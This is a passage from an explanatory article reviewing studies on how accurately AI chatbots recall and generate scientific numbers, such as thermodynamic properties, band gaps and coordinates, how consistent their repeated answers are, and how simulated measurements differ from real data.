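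In another part of the test, on whole components such as turbines and compressors, the models scored between 75 and 98 per cent on water but only 44 to 63 per cent on R-134a, a common refrigerant. Düzkar attributes this to a shortage of refrigerant data in the training text, which is plausible, but other factors could also have lowered the R-134a scores. There were only ten questions on R-134a, and most of them concerned compressors, which were the hardest component for every model. The models often multiplied by a compressor's efficiency where they should have divided. Enthalpy also has no natural zero, and publishers of R-134a tables have chosen different ones. The questions named the convention to use, but a model that had mostly seen another would be off by a constant amount. The R-134a scores therefore do not measure how well the models recall the refrigerant's properties.

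In a preliminary trial, giving the models access to CoolProp raised their lookup scores to nearly 100 per cent. This suggests that most lookup errors occurred because the models lacked the correct values, and few because they misread the questions.

### A melting point for helium

Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, asked base language models for the melting temperatures of the chemical elements, always took the most probable token, and compared the answers with a standard database. Helium has no melting temperature at normal pressure because it stays liquid however cold it gets, and it takes about 25 atmospheres to make it solid.

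The results cover three small models, Google's Gemma 3 1B (one billion parameters, or weights) and Gemma 2 2B (two billion), and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B (three billion). The larger the model, the more elements it got right. But all three gave melting temperatures for helium and for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to have measured one.

The prompt encouraged this because it began with the value of pi and the melting temperature of ice, which made another number the obvious continuation. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest adding an example whose answer is "NaN" ("not a number"), but they don't report testing this. Their models are also far smaller than any leading chatbot and had no training in conversation, so although the result illustrates the fault well, it can't be used to estimate how often the fault occurs in current chatbots.

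Some substances have calculated values but no measured ones. Squalane, an oil used in cosmetics, has no measured boiling point, but chemists can estimate one with the Joback method, which adds up contributions from the parts of the molecule. *Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (2026) asked models to apply the method to squalane and four other ingredients. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did best, but neither scored above 60 per cent. A chatbot that gives a boiling point for squalane without saying it is an estimate leaves out essential information.

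### Coordinates and elevations

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, Austria, to six decimal places. The sixth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 11 centimetres. Across 100 attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a root-mean-square error of 268 metres and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error of 317 metres.

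GPT-4o's answers were on average 214 metres too far north, with a north-south standard deviation of 153 metres. Gemini's were on average 316 metres too far north, but their standard deviation was only 18.5 metres, so its error was more than ten times as large as its spread across repeats. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known sights to the north, such as the Golden Roof, biased the answers towards them, but this is a guess because the test covered only one monument.

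The same researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini for the elevation of 840 points across Austria, 10 kilometres apart, and took the median of five replies for each point. GPT-4o's values were on average 114 metres too low and Gemini's 44 metres too low. Gemini's errors varied more, however, so its root-mean-square error (RMSE), which reflects both bias and scatter, was higher, at about 396 metres compared with 362 for GPT-4o. The largest errors exceeded 1,300 metres for GPT-4o and 1,700 for Gemini.

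Some of this error arises because the question asked for the elevation at a point, while the reference value was the median over a square 10 kilometres wide. In the Alps the two can differ by hundreds of metres, so even a perfect answer would have shown a large error in places.

Naming a place from its coordinates is harder still if the place is small. When Abbasi and colleagues asked which Austrian state each of the 840 points was in, GPT-4o was right 81 per cent of the time and Gemini 86 per cent. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 models for the city at given coordinates, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 23.0 per cent of cases. Wrong answers were often a famous city in the right country or region. The main obstacle for the strongest models was recalling which town lies where, not geometry, since GPT-5.1's distances between given coordinates were off by only about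 0.1 per cent on average.

### Supplied values that models replace

Users can avoid relying on recall by including the data in the question. *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (Loubet, Zittlau et al., 2025) tested models on problems of this kind, including one that gave water's density as 1,000 kg/m³ and its heat capacity as 4.2 kJ/(kg·K). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, released between 2022 and 2024, occasionally ignored the supplied data and used fluid properties from undisclosed sources instead. The researchers do not report how often this happened or mention it for GPT-4o or Mistral's le Chat, which they also tested.

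For water, the error would usually be small. If a model used a specific heat of 4.18 kJ/(kg·°C) instead of the supplied 4.2, the calculated heat needed to warm a kilogram by 30 degrees would change from 126.0 to 125.4 kilojoules. The substitution matters more when the supplied value is unusual for a good reason. A student might measure the density of a porous copper sample as 7.9 g/cm³ and ask for the mass of a larger piece. If the model used the textbook value of 8.96, the calculated mass would be 13 per cent too high.

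Models can also recall a value when the question does not name the property. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tests for this by comparing digits. When the first digit of a model's answer is right, the second will nearly always be right too if the model recalled the value, but only about one time in ten if it estimated it. For well-known values used as a control, the second digit was right in 87 per cent of such cases across nine models. Hiding the name of the property lowered this only to 83 per cent, evidently because the models could infer the property from the other values in the prompt.

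When the researchers converted the values to a different scale, the scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 nano fell to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 74 and 79 per cent, which suggests that they worked out the conversion and applied it to the value they recalled. A stronger model may therefore still answer from recalled values rather than from the data in the question.

### What predicts accuracy

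How often people have written a value down is probably the best predictor of how accurately a chatbot recalls it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between models' recall of 78 facts and page views for the Wikipedia articles about their subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts written by GPT-5 at 0.74 to 0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones.

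A subject can be famous without its numbers being well known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that fame helped models much more with names than with founding years, which fits the idea that each fact has to appear often enough itself. A chatbot that gives copper's density correctly may still get its thermal conductivity at 40 kelvin wrong, because far fewer texts mention that value.

Frequency probably also explains why accuracy differs between parts of the world. In *GPSBench*, the models named the right city for 14.7 per cent of the coordinates in North America and 2.6 per cent of those in South Asia. Truong and colleagues also cite WorldBench, a 2024 test of models on national statistics such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, in which error rates for sub-Saharan Africa were 1.5 times those for North America. *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, whose dataset controls for how popular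 each subject is, found no clear geographic bias, so the amount of text about a place may matter more than its location.

A model may have stored a rare fact and still fail to recall it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), models had stored facts from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages only about 5 percentage points more often than facts from the least popular fifth, but the gap in recalling the stored facts was far larger. This would help explain the effect of place names on recalled July temperatures, since a name may help the model recall a climate description that coordinates alone do not. It also means that rewording a question can sometimes improve the answer, although neither study tested this for scientific values.

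Recalled values are also more accurate for ordinary conditions, because people write more about lowland cities than about mountain ridges, and more about steam at 10 megapascals than at 25.3. Accuracy also depends on how sharply values change between nearby points. In flat country, a model can give the temperature of a town 50 kilometres away and be nearly right, but in the Himalayas the same substitution fails. Supercritical water has both problems, because few values are published and they change sharply from one to the next.

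A model has to predict a value when it has none to recall, as in tests of band gaps or new plastics. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) gave a Claude Opus model descriptions of how chemists had made various polymers and asked for their properties. Its average R² was −0.99. A perfect R² is 1, and always answering with the average value would score 0, so the model did considerably worse than that. The paper calls the model both "Claude 3 Opus" and "Claude 3 Opus 4.6", so it is unclear whether the result is for a model from 2024 or one from 2026.

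Model size is the third influence on accuracy. In the July test, GPT-5 had an RMSE of 3.49 °C, GPT-5-mini 3.68 and GPT-5-nano 5.29 under the same settings. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma had an RMSE of 4.49 °C, and the 12-billion version 5.16. Larger models are not consistently more accurate across families, since ClimateGPT has 70 billion parameters and came last.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them. For the 16 models whose size was known and whose design was comparable, they fitted

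quality = *σ*(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants fitted to the data. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Very small models on rare topics are at the flat bottom of the curve, where almost everything they output is invented, and large models on popular topics approach the flat top.

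The number of parameters in a model and the number of works on a topic together explain 60 per cent of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and between 74 and 94 per cent within a single model family. In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in works on a topic raised it by about 0.08 across all four families. Because quality rises with the logarithm of each quantity, each further gain of the same size requires another tenfold increase, so larger models should improve on obscure values only slowly.

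The formula probably applies better to whether a recalled value matches the reference digits exactly than to how large the error is, because a density can be nearly right and an invented title cannot.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Nobody appears to have published results from the July temperature test, ThermoQA, the melting-point test or the Austrian coordinates test for a model released since July 2026. Even recent papers often use older models. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, August 2026) contains 46,060 geographical questions, but the strongest model tested was Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025. Without tools, it answered 93.5 per cent of the questions and got 22.7 per cent of the total right. Most of the questions require calculation, so the result does not mainly measure recall.

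*Molecular Déjà Vu* (September 2026) is the closest test. It examines whether models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, reproduce molecular properties such as boiling points digit by digit. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. An exact match of several digits is good evidence that a model has memorised a published value, but it does not show how accurate the model is on a compound missing from the published data.

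General tests of factual recall do cover newer models, and they show rapid progress. Artificial Analysis scores each model on its knowledge test by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis later reported a score of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before it removed questions that had become too easy.

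On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer roughly two thirds of the time instead of declining or answering in part.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to only 11 per cent of the questions it did not get right. These figures imply that it answered about 59 per cent of all questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Someone filling a table with scientific values would usually be better off with a few more gaps and far fewer errors.

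The test's questions cover law, business, health, software and the humanities as well as science, and the score does not measure how far off a wrong number is. A model could therefore score much higher than GPT-5 and still overestimate temperatures in the high mountains by 11 °C.

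## When a chatbot's answers contradict each other

Most people who ask a chatbot for a number have no reference value at hand, but they can compare the chatbot's answers with each other. If a chatbot gives the melting point of an alloy as 1,083 °C in one chat and 1,150 °C in the next, at least one answer is wrong. The answers may also contradict each other when the user writes the alloy's formula instead of its name. Or the chatbot may say that one alloy melts at a higher temperature than another, and then give it the lower melting point.

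Agreement is weaker evidence than contradiction, because two matching answers may both be wrong.

### The same question, asked again

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 25 language models for a material's band gap or dielectric constant, giving them only its chemical formula. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through the material, measured in electronvolts (eV). The dielectric constant describes how strongly the material weakens an electric field. The reference values, 38,644 band gaps between 0 and 8 eV and 4,870 dielectric constants between about 1.5 and 100, came from a database of computed properties. The researchers used four fifths of each set for training and the rest for testing. The newest models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025.

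Each model answered every question ten times. To measure how much the ten answers varied, the researchers computed their entropy,

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer *i*. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, eight of one value and two of another have 0.50, and ten different answers have 2.30. The formula ignores how far apart the answers are, so eight answers of 3.2 eV and two of 3.3 score the same as eight of 3.2 and two of 9.0.

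Before any extra training on materials data, the models gave nearly the same numbers from run to run, but the numbers were inaccurate. Venugopal and colleagues call this pattern "confident hallucination". GPT-4.1 had an RMSE of 1.3 eV for band gaps, and Llama-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, had 2.2 eV. Silicon's band gap is only 1.1 eV, so errors of this size can make a semiconductor look like a metal or an insulator. For dielectric constants, the RMSE ranged from 5.4 to 29.

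When the same models were asked which of seven crystal systems a compound belongs to, they were right 13 to 39 per cent of the time, and their answers varied a great deal between runs. Disagreement between runs was a useful warning of error when the answer was a word, but it gave little warning when the answer was a number.

The numbers were steady partly because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which suppresses random variation. The toy model in the first section, which answers 8.96 for copper's density 64 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, would give that answer more than 99.99 per cent of the time at 0.1. A student using a chatbot at an ordinary temperature would probably see more variation. But the crystal-system questions used the same temperature, so the setting does not explain why words varied and numbers did not.

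The errors may also look somewhat larger than they are. A band gap depends on how the atoms are arranged, not just on the formula. Computed band gaps also tend to be too low, so a model that correctly recalled silicon's measured value would be scored as less accurate. Neither point affects the finding that the answers were steady.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models by training them further on examples of the task. The best RMSE fell to 0.70 eV for band gaps and 1.8 for dielectric constants. Entropy rose for some models and fell for others, whereas it should have fallen for all of them if steadier answers signalled accuracy. For GPT-4o, the band-gap error fell from 1.5 to 0.80 eV while the entropy roughly doubled. Some of that increase may reflect only formatting, because "3.2" and "3.20" can count as different answers.

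Some models also held more information than their written answers showed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Venugopal and colleagues took these lists from three fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters and trained small separate programs to predict the properties from them. The programs that used the middle layers predicted band gaps at least as accurately as the models' written answers. They were much less accurate for dielectric constants, with an RMSE of 6 to 7 against 2.3 for the written answers, although most of that difference disappeared for compounds with typical values.

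This result suggests that a model loses some accuracy when it turns its internal signals into digits. But the small programs had themselves learned from thousands of reference values, so the result does not show that the model contains the right band gap and fails to write it down. In any case, users of a chatbot cannot read its inner layers.

Repeating a question months later can also give a different result. Venugopal and colleagues asked four GPT models the same band-gap questions several times over the 18 months to December 2025.

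| Model | Average RMSE (eV) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

The 43 per cent deviation arose because OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" to a different version of the model on 20 November 2024. The error jumped within a day. The other deviations, of 9 to 19 per cent, are a better guide to ordinary drift, but they describe only the overall error, which could stay the same even if many individual answers changed.

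A newer model, tested at a higher temperature, gave the same wrong answer to one question every time. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, gave three models 21 physics questions that had never been online, 30 times each, at a temperature of 0.7. One question shows a drone flying straight across a river while a boat moves along it, and asks how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The drone always moves faster as seen from the boat than from the bank, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that this was impossible to determine without the speeds. It misread the drawing in the same way each time, then correctly applied the physics to what it thought the drawing showed. The researchers had switched its reasoning mode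 off, but with reasoning on it still got only 2 to 4 runs in 30 right. Of the 267 students who took the test, 84 per cent answered the question correctly.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can expose an error that repeating it does not. In the same test, the English version of one question used the word "comoving" for a reference frame that travels with an object. GPT-5.2 answered it wrongly in 97 per cent of runs, apparently because it interpreted the word in a specialised sense from relativity. When Tufino and colleagues replaced "comoving" with "attached", the model answered correctly in 80 per cent of runs.

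Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured such changes in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 16 open models, from GPT-J to Llama 3. They always took the option the model rated most probable, so random sampling did not cause the changes. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they changed only the order of the answer options, in 20 different ways, which should make no difference to someone who knows the answer.

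Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35 per cent with every version of the prompt, varying by well below one percentage point, but it changed its answer to 61 per cent of the questions at least once. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the same accuracy but changed its answer to only 31 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues use the term "prompt multiplicity" for this effect, in which different forms of a prompt give the same overall score but different answers to individual questions, so the scores alone don't show that wording matters.

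A question whose answer changes in only one of 20 versions is not very unstable, so the researchers also used a stricter measure. For each question, they computed the probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer, and counted the question as stable if this was at least 0.8. A nine-to-one split in the answers gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which counts as stable, while an eight-to-two split gives 0.68, which does not. The models' accuracy was 25 to 30 per cent on Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, but they gave stable correct answers to only about 15 to 20 per cent of the questions. The rest of their correct answers depended on the form of the prompt.

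On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable, presumably because the models had learned the misconceptions from many texts. Far more answers were unstable on Med-HALT, and most of the clear examples had numerical answers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose 1, 2, 3 or 4 (the correct answer) depending on the order of the options.

This seems to conflict with the steady numbers in the materials study, but the two studies varied different things. Venugopal and colleagues repeated the same question, while Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt and removed the randomness. A number could be steady in the first test and unstable in the second. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the effect, since small models are often biased towards particular answer positions or letters. A student who asks for a density would not encounter this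 bias, because the question has no answer options.

Chemistry offers a natural way to test whether rewording a question changes a chatbot's answer, because the same substance can have several names. Aspirin is also called 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, and in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, it is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. One molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, and *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) used these variants to see how much a model's answers changed.

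*Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models on 896 drugs, using each drug's common name, systematic name and SMILES string in turn. Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model from 2024, counted the nitrogen atoms correctly for 40 per cent of the drugs by common name, 52 per cent by systematic name and 62 per cent by SMILES. A drug has the same number of nitrogen atoms however it is written, so the model must have contradicted itself on many of them. When asked what the drugs treat, it scored highest with common names, at 44 per cent, and below 1 per cent with SMILES.

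The models could recognise a molecule and still get its medical use wrong. ChemDFM-v2.0, a model trained for chemistry, correctly named 62 of the drugs from their SMILES strings. It gave the right medical use for 40 per cent of those 62 when asked by name, but for only 3 per cent when asked by SMILES. Adding the name to the SMILES string restored more than nine tenths of the lost accuracy in all the models Saadi and Wang tested this way. A student asking about a compound would do well to give both its name and its SMILES string.

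Researchers paired chemical structures with the names of similar but different molecules and asked models whether each pair matched. The models rejected between 18 and 43 per cent of the false pairs. When asked about a mismatched pair, they mostly relied on the name to say what the drug was used for and on the structure to say whether it contained a benzene ring. A single reply could therefore describe two different substances without any sign of it.

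Letting a chatbot look things up removes some of these contradictions and adds others. When Ganesh and colleagues gave their models passages from Wikipedia, more answers became correct and stable. But rewording the prompt could change which passage the search program found. For Llama 3 8B, this happened with 70 per cent of the questions whose answers were unstable and 29 per cent of those with stable correct answers. In one case, the model had consistently given 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With search, it gave the correct year, 1989, only when the prompt's wording led to the right passage.

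### Different questions with linked answers

A chatbot can also contradict itself across questions that look unrelated. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, for quantities such as river lengths, mountain elevations and atomic numbers. Separately, they asked the models which of two items had the larger value. The models often picked the item for which they had given the smaller number.

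When a model's direct comparison of two items contradicted the numbers it gave for them, ranking the items by those numbers was consistently more accurate. A student who wants to know which of two metals is denser would therefore do better to ask for both densities and compare them. The direct comparisons depended heavily on which item came first in the question, and somewhat on which was more famous. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. All the models used their own numbers more when they wrote out their reasoning.

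Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, built a test in which the linked answers form a series. From each of several crystals, such as silver and titanium dioxide, they used a computer to cut spherical nanoparticles with radii from 10 to 30 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They gave ten AI models a file describing the crystal and asked for the density, volume and average distance between neighbouring atoms for particles of various sizes. Each model answered every question five times.

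A model's hallucination score rises when it gives physically impossible values, such as a negative density or a volume beyond set limits, and when its repeated answers disagree. A separate score measures the spread of the repeated answers as the average standard deviation of the five. A third score is based on whether the predicted changes between sizes rank in the same order as the true changes, with a penalty subtracted for errors in the predicted magnitudes.

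The trend score catches mistakes that the other two scores can miss. Perfect spheres with radii of 10, 20 and 30 ångströms have volumes of about 4,200, 33,500 and 113,100 cubic ångströms. If a model answered 4,000, 30,000 and 28,000 every time, its answers would not vary between repeats, and none would be impossible on its own. But a sphere's volume cannot fall as its radius grows, so a reader could see the error without knowing any of the true volumes.

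Polat and colleagues published the spread and the average error on a logarithmic scale. The table shows them converted back to a linear scale for four models, using particles of 13 to 27 ångströms and prompts without worked examples. The figures combine three quantities in different units, and volume probably accounts for most of each figure because its values are thousands of times larger than the others.

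| Model | Spread of the five answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 16 | 710 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27 | 20,800 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 520 | 3,430 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 6,700 | 11,400 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, was almost as consistent across repeated answers as GPT-5 Mini, but its average error was about 29 times as large. Someone who judged the models only by the spread of their repeated answers would have trusted Claude 3 Haiku more than Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose answers varied much more but were much closer to the truth. For the smallest and largest particles, GPT-5 Mini's spread rose from 16 to about 570, while its error less than doubled.

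Some of SCALAR's scores need to be read carefully. The hallucination score and the spread overlap, because disagreement between repeats counts towards both. The scores also leave out replies that the marking program could not read. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest hallucination score of any model when given one worked example, but the program could not read 94 per cent of its replies, so its score is based on only the other 6 per cent.

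Polat and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. With three worked examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning reduced the hallucination score of all ten models but made several much less consistent. With one example, most models improved in both respects, but some got the trends wrong more often.

The errors fell because these values can be calculated, so a model that writes out the calculation has an advantage over one that guesses. Simple formulas applied to the crystal file, without a language model, gave the atomic spacing to within 1.9 per cent and the volume to within 14.7 per cent on average.

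Consistency probably falls because a longer calculation allows more errors, and each run can make a different one. Suppose a model that answers at once gives the volume of a sphere of radius 20 ångströms as 20,000 cubic ångströms all five times. The answers have no spread, but each is 13,500 too low. When the model writes out its steps, it gets the correct 33,500 four times, but once it omits the factor 4/3 and gets 25,100. The average error falls to about 1,700, while the spread rises from zero to more than 3,000. Longer replies are also more likely to break the required format, which makes an answer invalid even if the number is right. Polat and colleagues acknowledge that formatting problems make it hard to tell how much step-by-step reasoning improves the physics.

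### What repeated asking can detect

Several programs flag errors by looking for disagreement between a chatbot's answers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, explains that SelfCheckGPT, an early example, is based on the idea that repeated answers should agree if a statement is factual and vary if the model made it up. A student can do a similar check by hand by asking the same question in several new chats.

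Asking a question more times makes it easier to detect variation in the answers. The toy model of copper's density, with its four possible answers, would give the same answer twice in a row 47 per cent of the time, so asking twice would often miss the variation. Five answers would all agree only about 10 per cent of the time. But if a model gives the same value in 99 runs out of 100, five answers will all agree 95 per cent of the time, whether that value is right or wrong.

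Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how much stable errors affect programs that detect chatbot errors. They put trivia and science questions to four open models and collected each model's most probable answer to each question, plus 15 random ones. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. They then tested four types of error detector on these errors and on errors that varied between answers.

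One of the detectors, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. The usual score for a detector is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

The method fails partly because of how entropy is defined. Sixteen answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so the method can never rate them as more suspicious than a correct answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated asking may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors in a larger model.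 *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that confidently repeated errors form a distinct group, and that the same question can cause a repeated error in one model and not in another.

Ganesh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by testing four detection scores on their 16 models. The scores separated stable answers from unstable ones more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. On Med-HALT, for example, entropy clearly distinguished stable from unstable answers but showed no significant difference between right and wrong ones. However, some scores made both distinctions, and the researchers used simple detectors although better ones exist.

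Chatbots can answer hard questions consistently and still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to graduate-level science and competition mathematics questions, with 50 runs per question. In about three quarters of the science cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in more than 80 per cent of runs, and in 48 per cent of those cases that answer was wrong. Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format, since the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent when the options were reordered. Participants in a university course ran the tests without recording the exact model versions, so the 48 per cent figure is rough.

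Reasoning models make fewer errors, but they are more likely to repeat the ones they make. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, which doesn't change the model's weights. The paper measures the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five of eight runs give one wrong answer and three give another, that probability is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2)/(8 × 7), or 0.46. Switching reasoning on raised it in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. The share of questions that the model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37 to 14 per cent.

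This result isn't directly comparable with SCALAR's finding that step-by-step reasoning made answers less consistent. SCALAR measures the spread of all the answers, so one extreme value counts heavily, while Althoubi counts only exact matches among the wrong answers. Qwen3's developers had also trained it to reason, whereas Polat and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt.

Agreement between answers is still a useful signal on average. Althoubi's detection scores for agreement ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 on mathematics problems and from 0.81 to 0.89 on his other test sets. Even the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues removed many errors. Repeating a question works well when the model is picking among several plausible digits, but it fails when training, the wording or a misread diagram leads the model to much the same wrong answer each time, as with Gemini's coordinates for the column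 in Innsbruck.

Rewording and linked questions can reveal some of these stable errors, but only if they make the model produce the number in a different way. Suppose a chatbot always gives the density of lead as 12.14 g/cm³ instead of 11.34. If asked in the same chat for the mass of 10 cubic centimetres, it will probably multiply and answer 121.4 grams, which agrees with the wrong density. If asked in a new chat for lead's molar volume, which reference tables list separately, it may recall the correct 18.3 cubic centimetres per mole. This conflicts with the density it gave, because lead's molar mass of 207.2 grams divided by 12.14 gives only 17.1. Users can use physical laws to check their own tables for similar conflicts. However, *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that many false statements contradict nothing else the model has written.

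## Invented measurements and how they differ from real ones

A reader can correct a wrong density by looking it up. But no reference book lists the masses and volumes of ten particular copper cylinders, so if a chatbot invents them, the reader has little besides the table itself to judge whether they are real.

Synthetic data, which come from a program or model instead of an instrument, are invented but have honest uses. Because privacy rules restrict access to real patient records, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, had GPT-4o generate records of surgical patients and compared them with a real database. A teacher might hand out a simulated table of planetary orbits as an exercise. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) distinguishes fabricated data from simulations that researchers document. Simulated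 data can therefore become fabricated without any change to the numbers, for instance if a student copies a practice table into a laboratory report without saying that it is simulated.

### What a real measurement contains

A real reading depends on the instrument as well as on the thing measured. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, express this as

reading(*t*) = *M*[*S*(*t*)] + *η*(*t*)

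where *S*(*t*) is the true state at time *t*, *M* is the effect of the instrument and *η*(*t*) is noise. Some noise changes at random from one reading to the next. Drift is slower, as when a balance warms up and its readings creep upwards.

Drift shows in the order of the readings. Suppose a balance gives 50.00, 50.01, 50.02, 50.03 and 50.04 grams for the same weight. The usual measure of how far neighbouring readings resemble each other is the autocorrelation,

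*r* = Σ *d*ₜ*d*ₜ₊₁ / Σ *d*ₜ²

where *d*ₜ is a reading's deviation from the average. In hundredths of a gram, the deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so *r* is 4/10, or 0.4. In the order 50.02, 50.00, 50.04, 50.01, 50.03, the same readings give −0.7. Their average and standard deviation do not change, so a check of those two figures alone would miss the difference.

Instruments also round their readings. The Arduino Uno, a small computer board popular in teaching laboratories, converts voltages between 0 and 5 volts into 1,024 levels about 4.9 millivolts apart. A single reading can be 2.500 or 2.505 volts but nothing in between, although the average of many readings can fall between them. Every instrument also has a limited range, so a sensor built for currents up to 20 amperes cannot properly measure 50 amperes.

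### A simulated spring experiment from 2023

Low and Kalender (2023), in *Data Dialogue with ChatGPT*, gave a first-year physics exercise to ChatGPT with GPT-4 and Code Interpreter, then a new feature that let it write and run Python. In the exercise, students hang masses from a spring, measure how far it stretches and calculate its stiffness, the spring constant, from *k* = *mg*/*x*. They then calculate it again by timing the spring's oscillations. The instructions gave the expected value as 51.5 newtons per metre.

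After a simple request for data, ChatGPT produced ten rows. The first had a mass of 0.484169 kilograms and an extension of 0.095108 metres, but a ruler can't measure an extension to a thousandth of a millimetre. All ten rows were supposed to describe one spring, yet the spring constants ranged from 37.2 to 68.1 newtons per metre, with stated uncertainties of about 2 for the lowest and 4 for the highest. ChatGPT had scattered the extensions by about 20 millimetres while stating uncertainties of only 1 to 3 millimetres.

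A more detailed request produced points that lay near a straight line and gave a spring constant of 52.12 ± 0.65, which agrees with the expected value. This time the fault was in the scatter, which the program had set at 5 per cent of each extension. A mass of 50 grams stretches such a spring by 9.5 millimetres and a mass of 800 grams by 152 millimetres, so the typical error grew from 0.5 to 7.6 millimetres. A ruler's reading error is about the same for small and large extensions. Low and Kalender therefore call the data unrealistic, and they doubt that a beginner would notice.

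Some real instruments have errors that grow with the reading, so uneven scatter does not prove that measurements were invented. A reader has to compare the scatter with the errors expected from the instrument that supposedly produced it.

The same study also used real measurements made by students. ChatGPT analysed these correctly and got the same results as the researchers. The stretching method gave 50.86 ± 2.80 newtons per metre, but the oscillation method gave 65.97 ± 0.75, and the points fitted their line badly, so something had evidently gone wrong in the laboratory. The simulated data contained no such disagreement because the program had started from 51.5 and worked backwards, which meant both methods were bound to return roughly that value.

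Repeating the request could still produce an absurd result. In an early trial, Low and Kalender made the same request in four separate chats. Three led to reasonable spring constants, but the fourth led to 36,859.69 newtons per metre, more than 700 times the expected value.

### Data that obey Ohm's law too well

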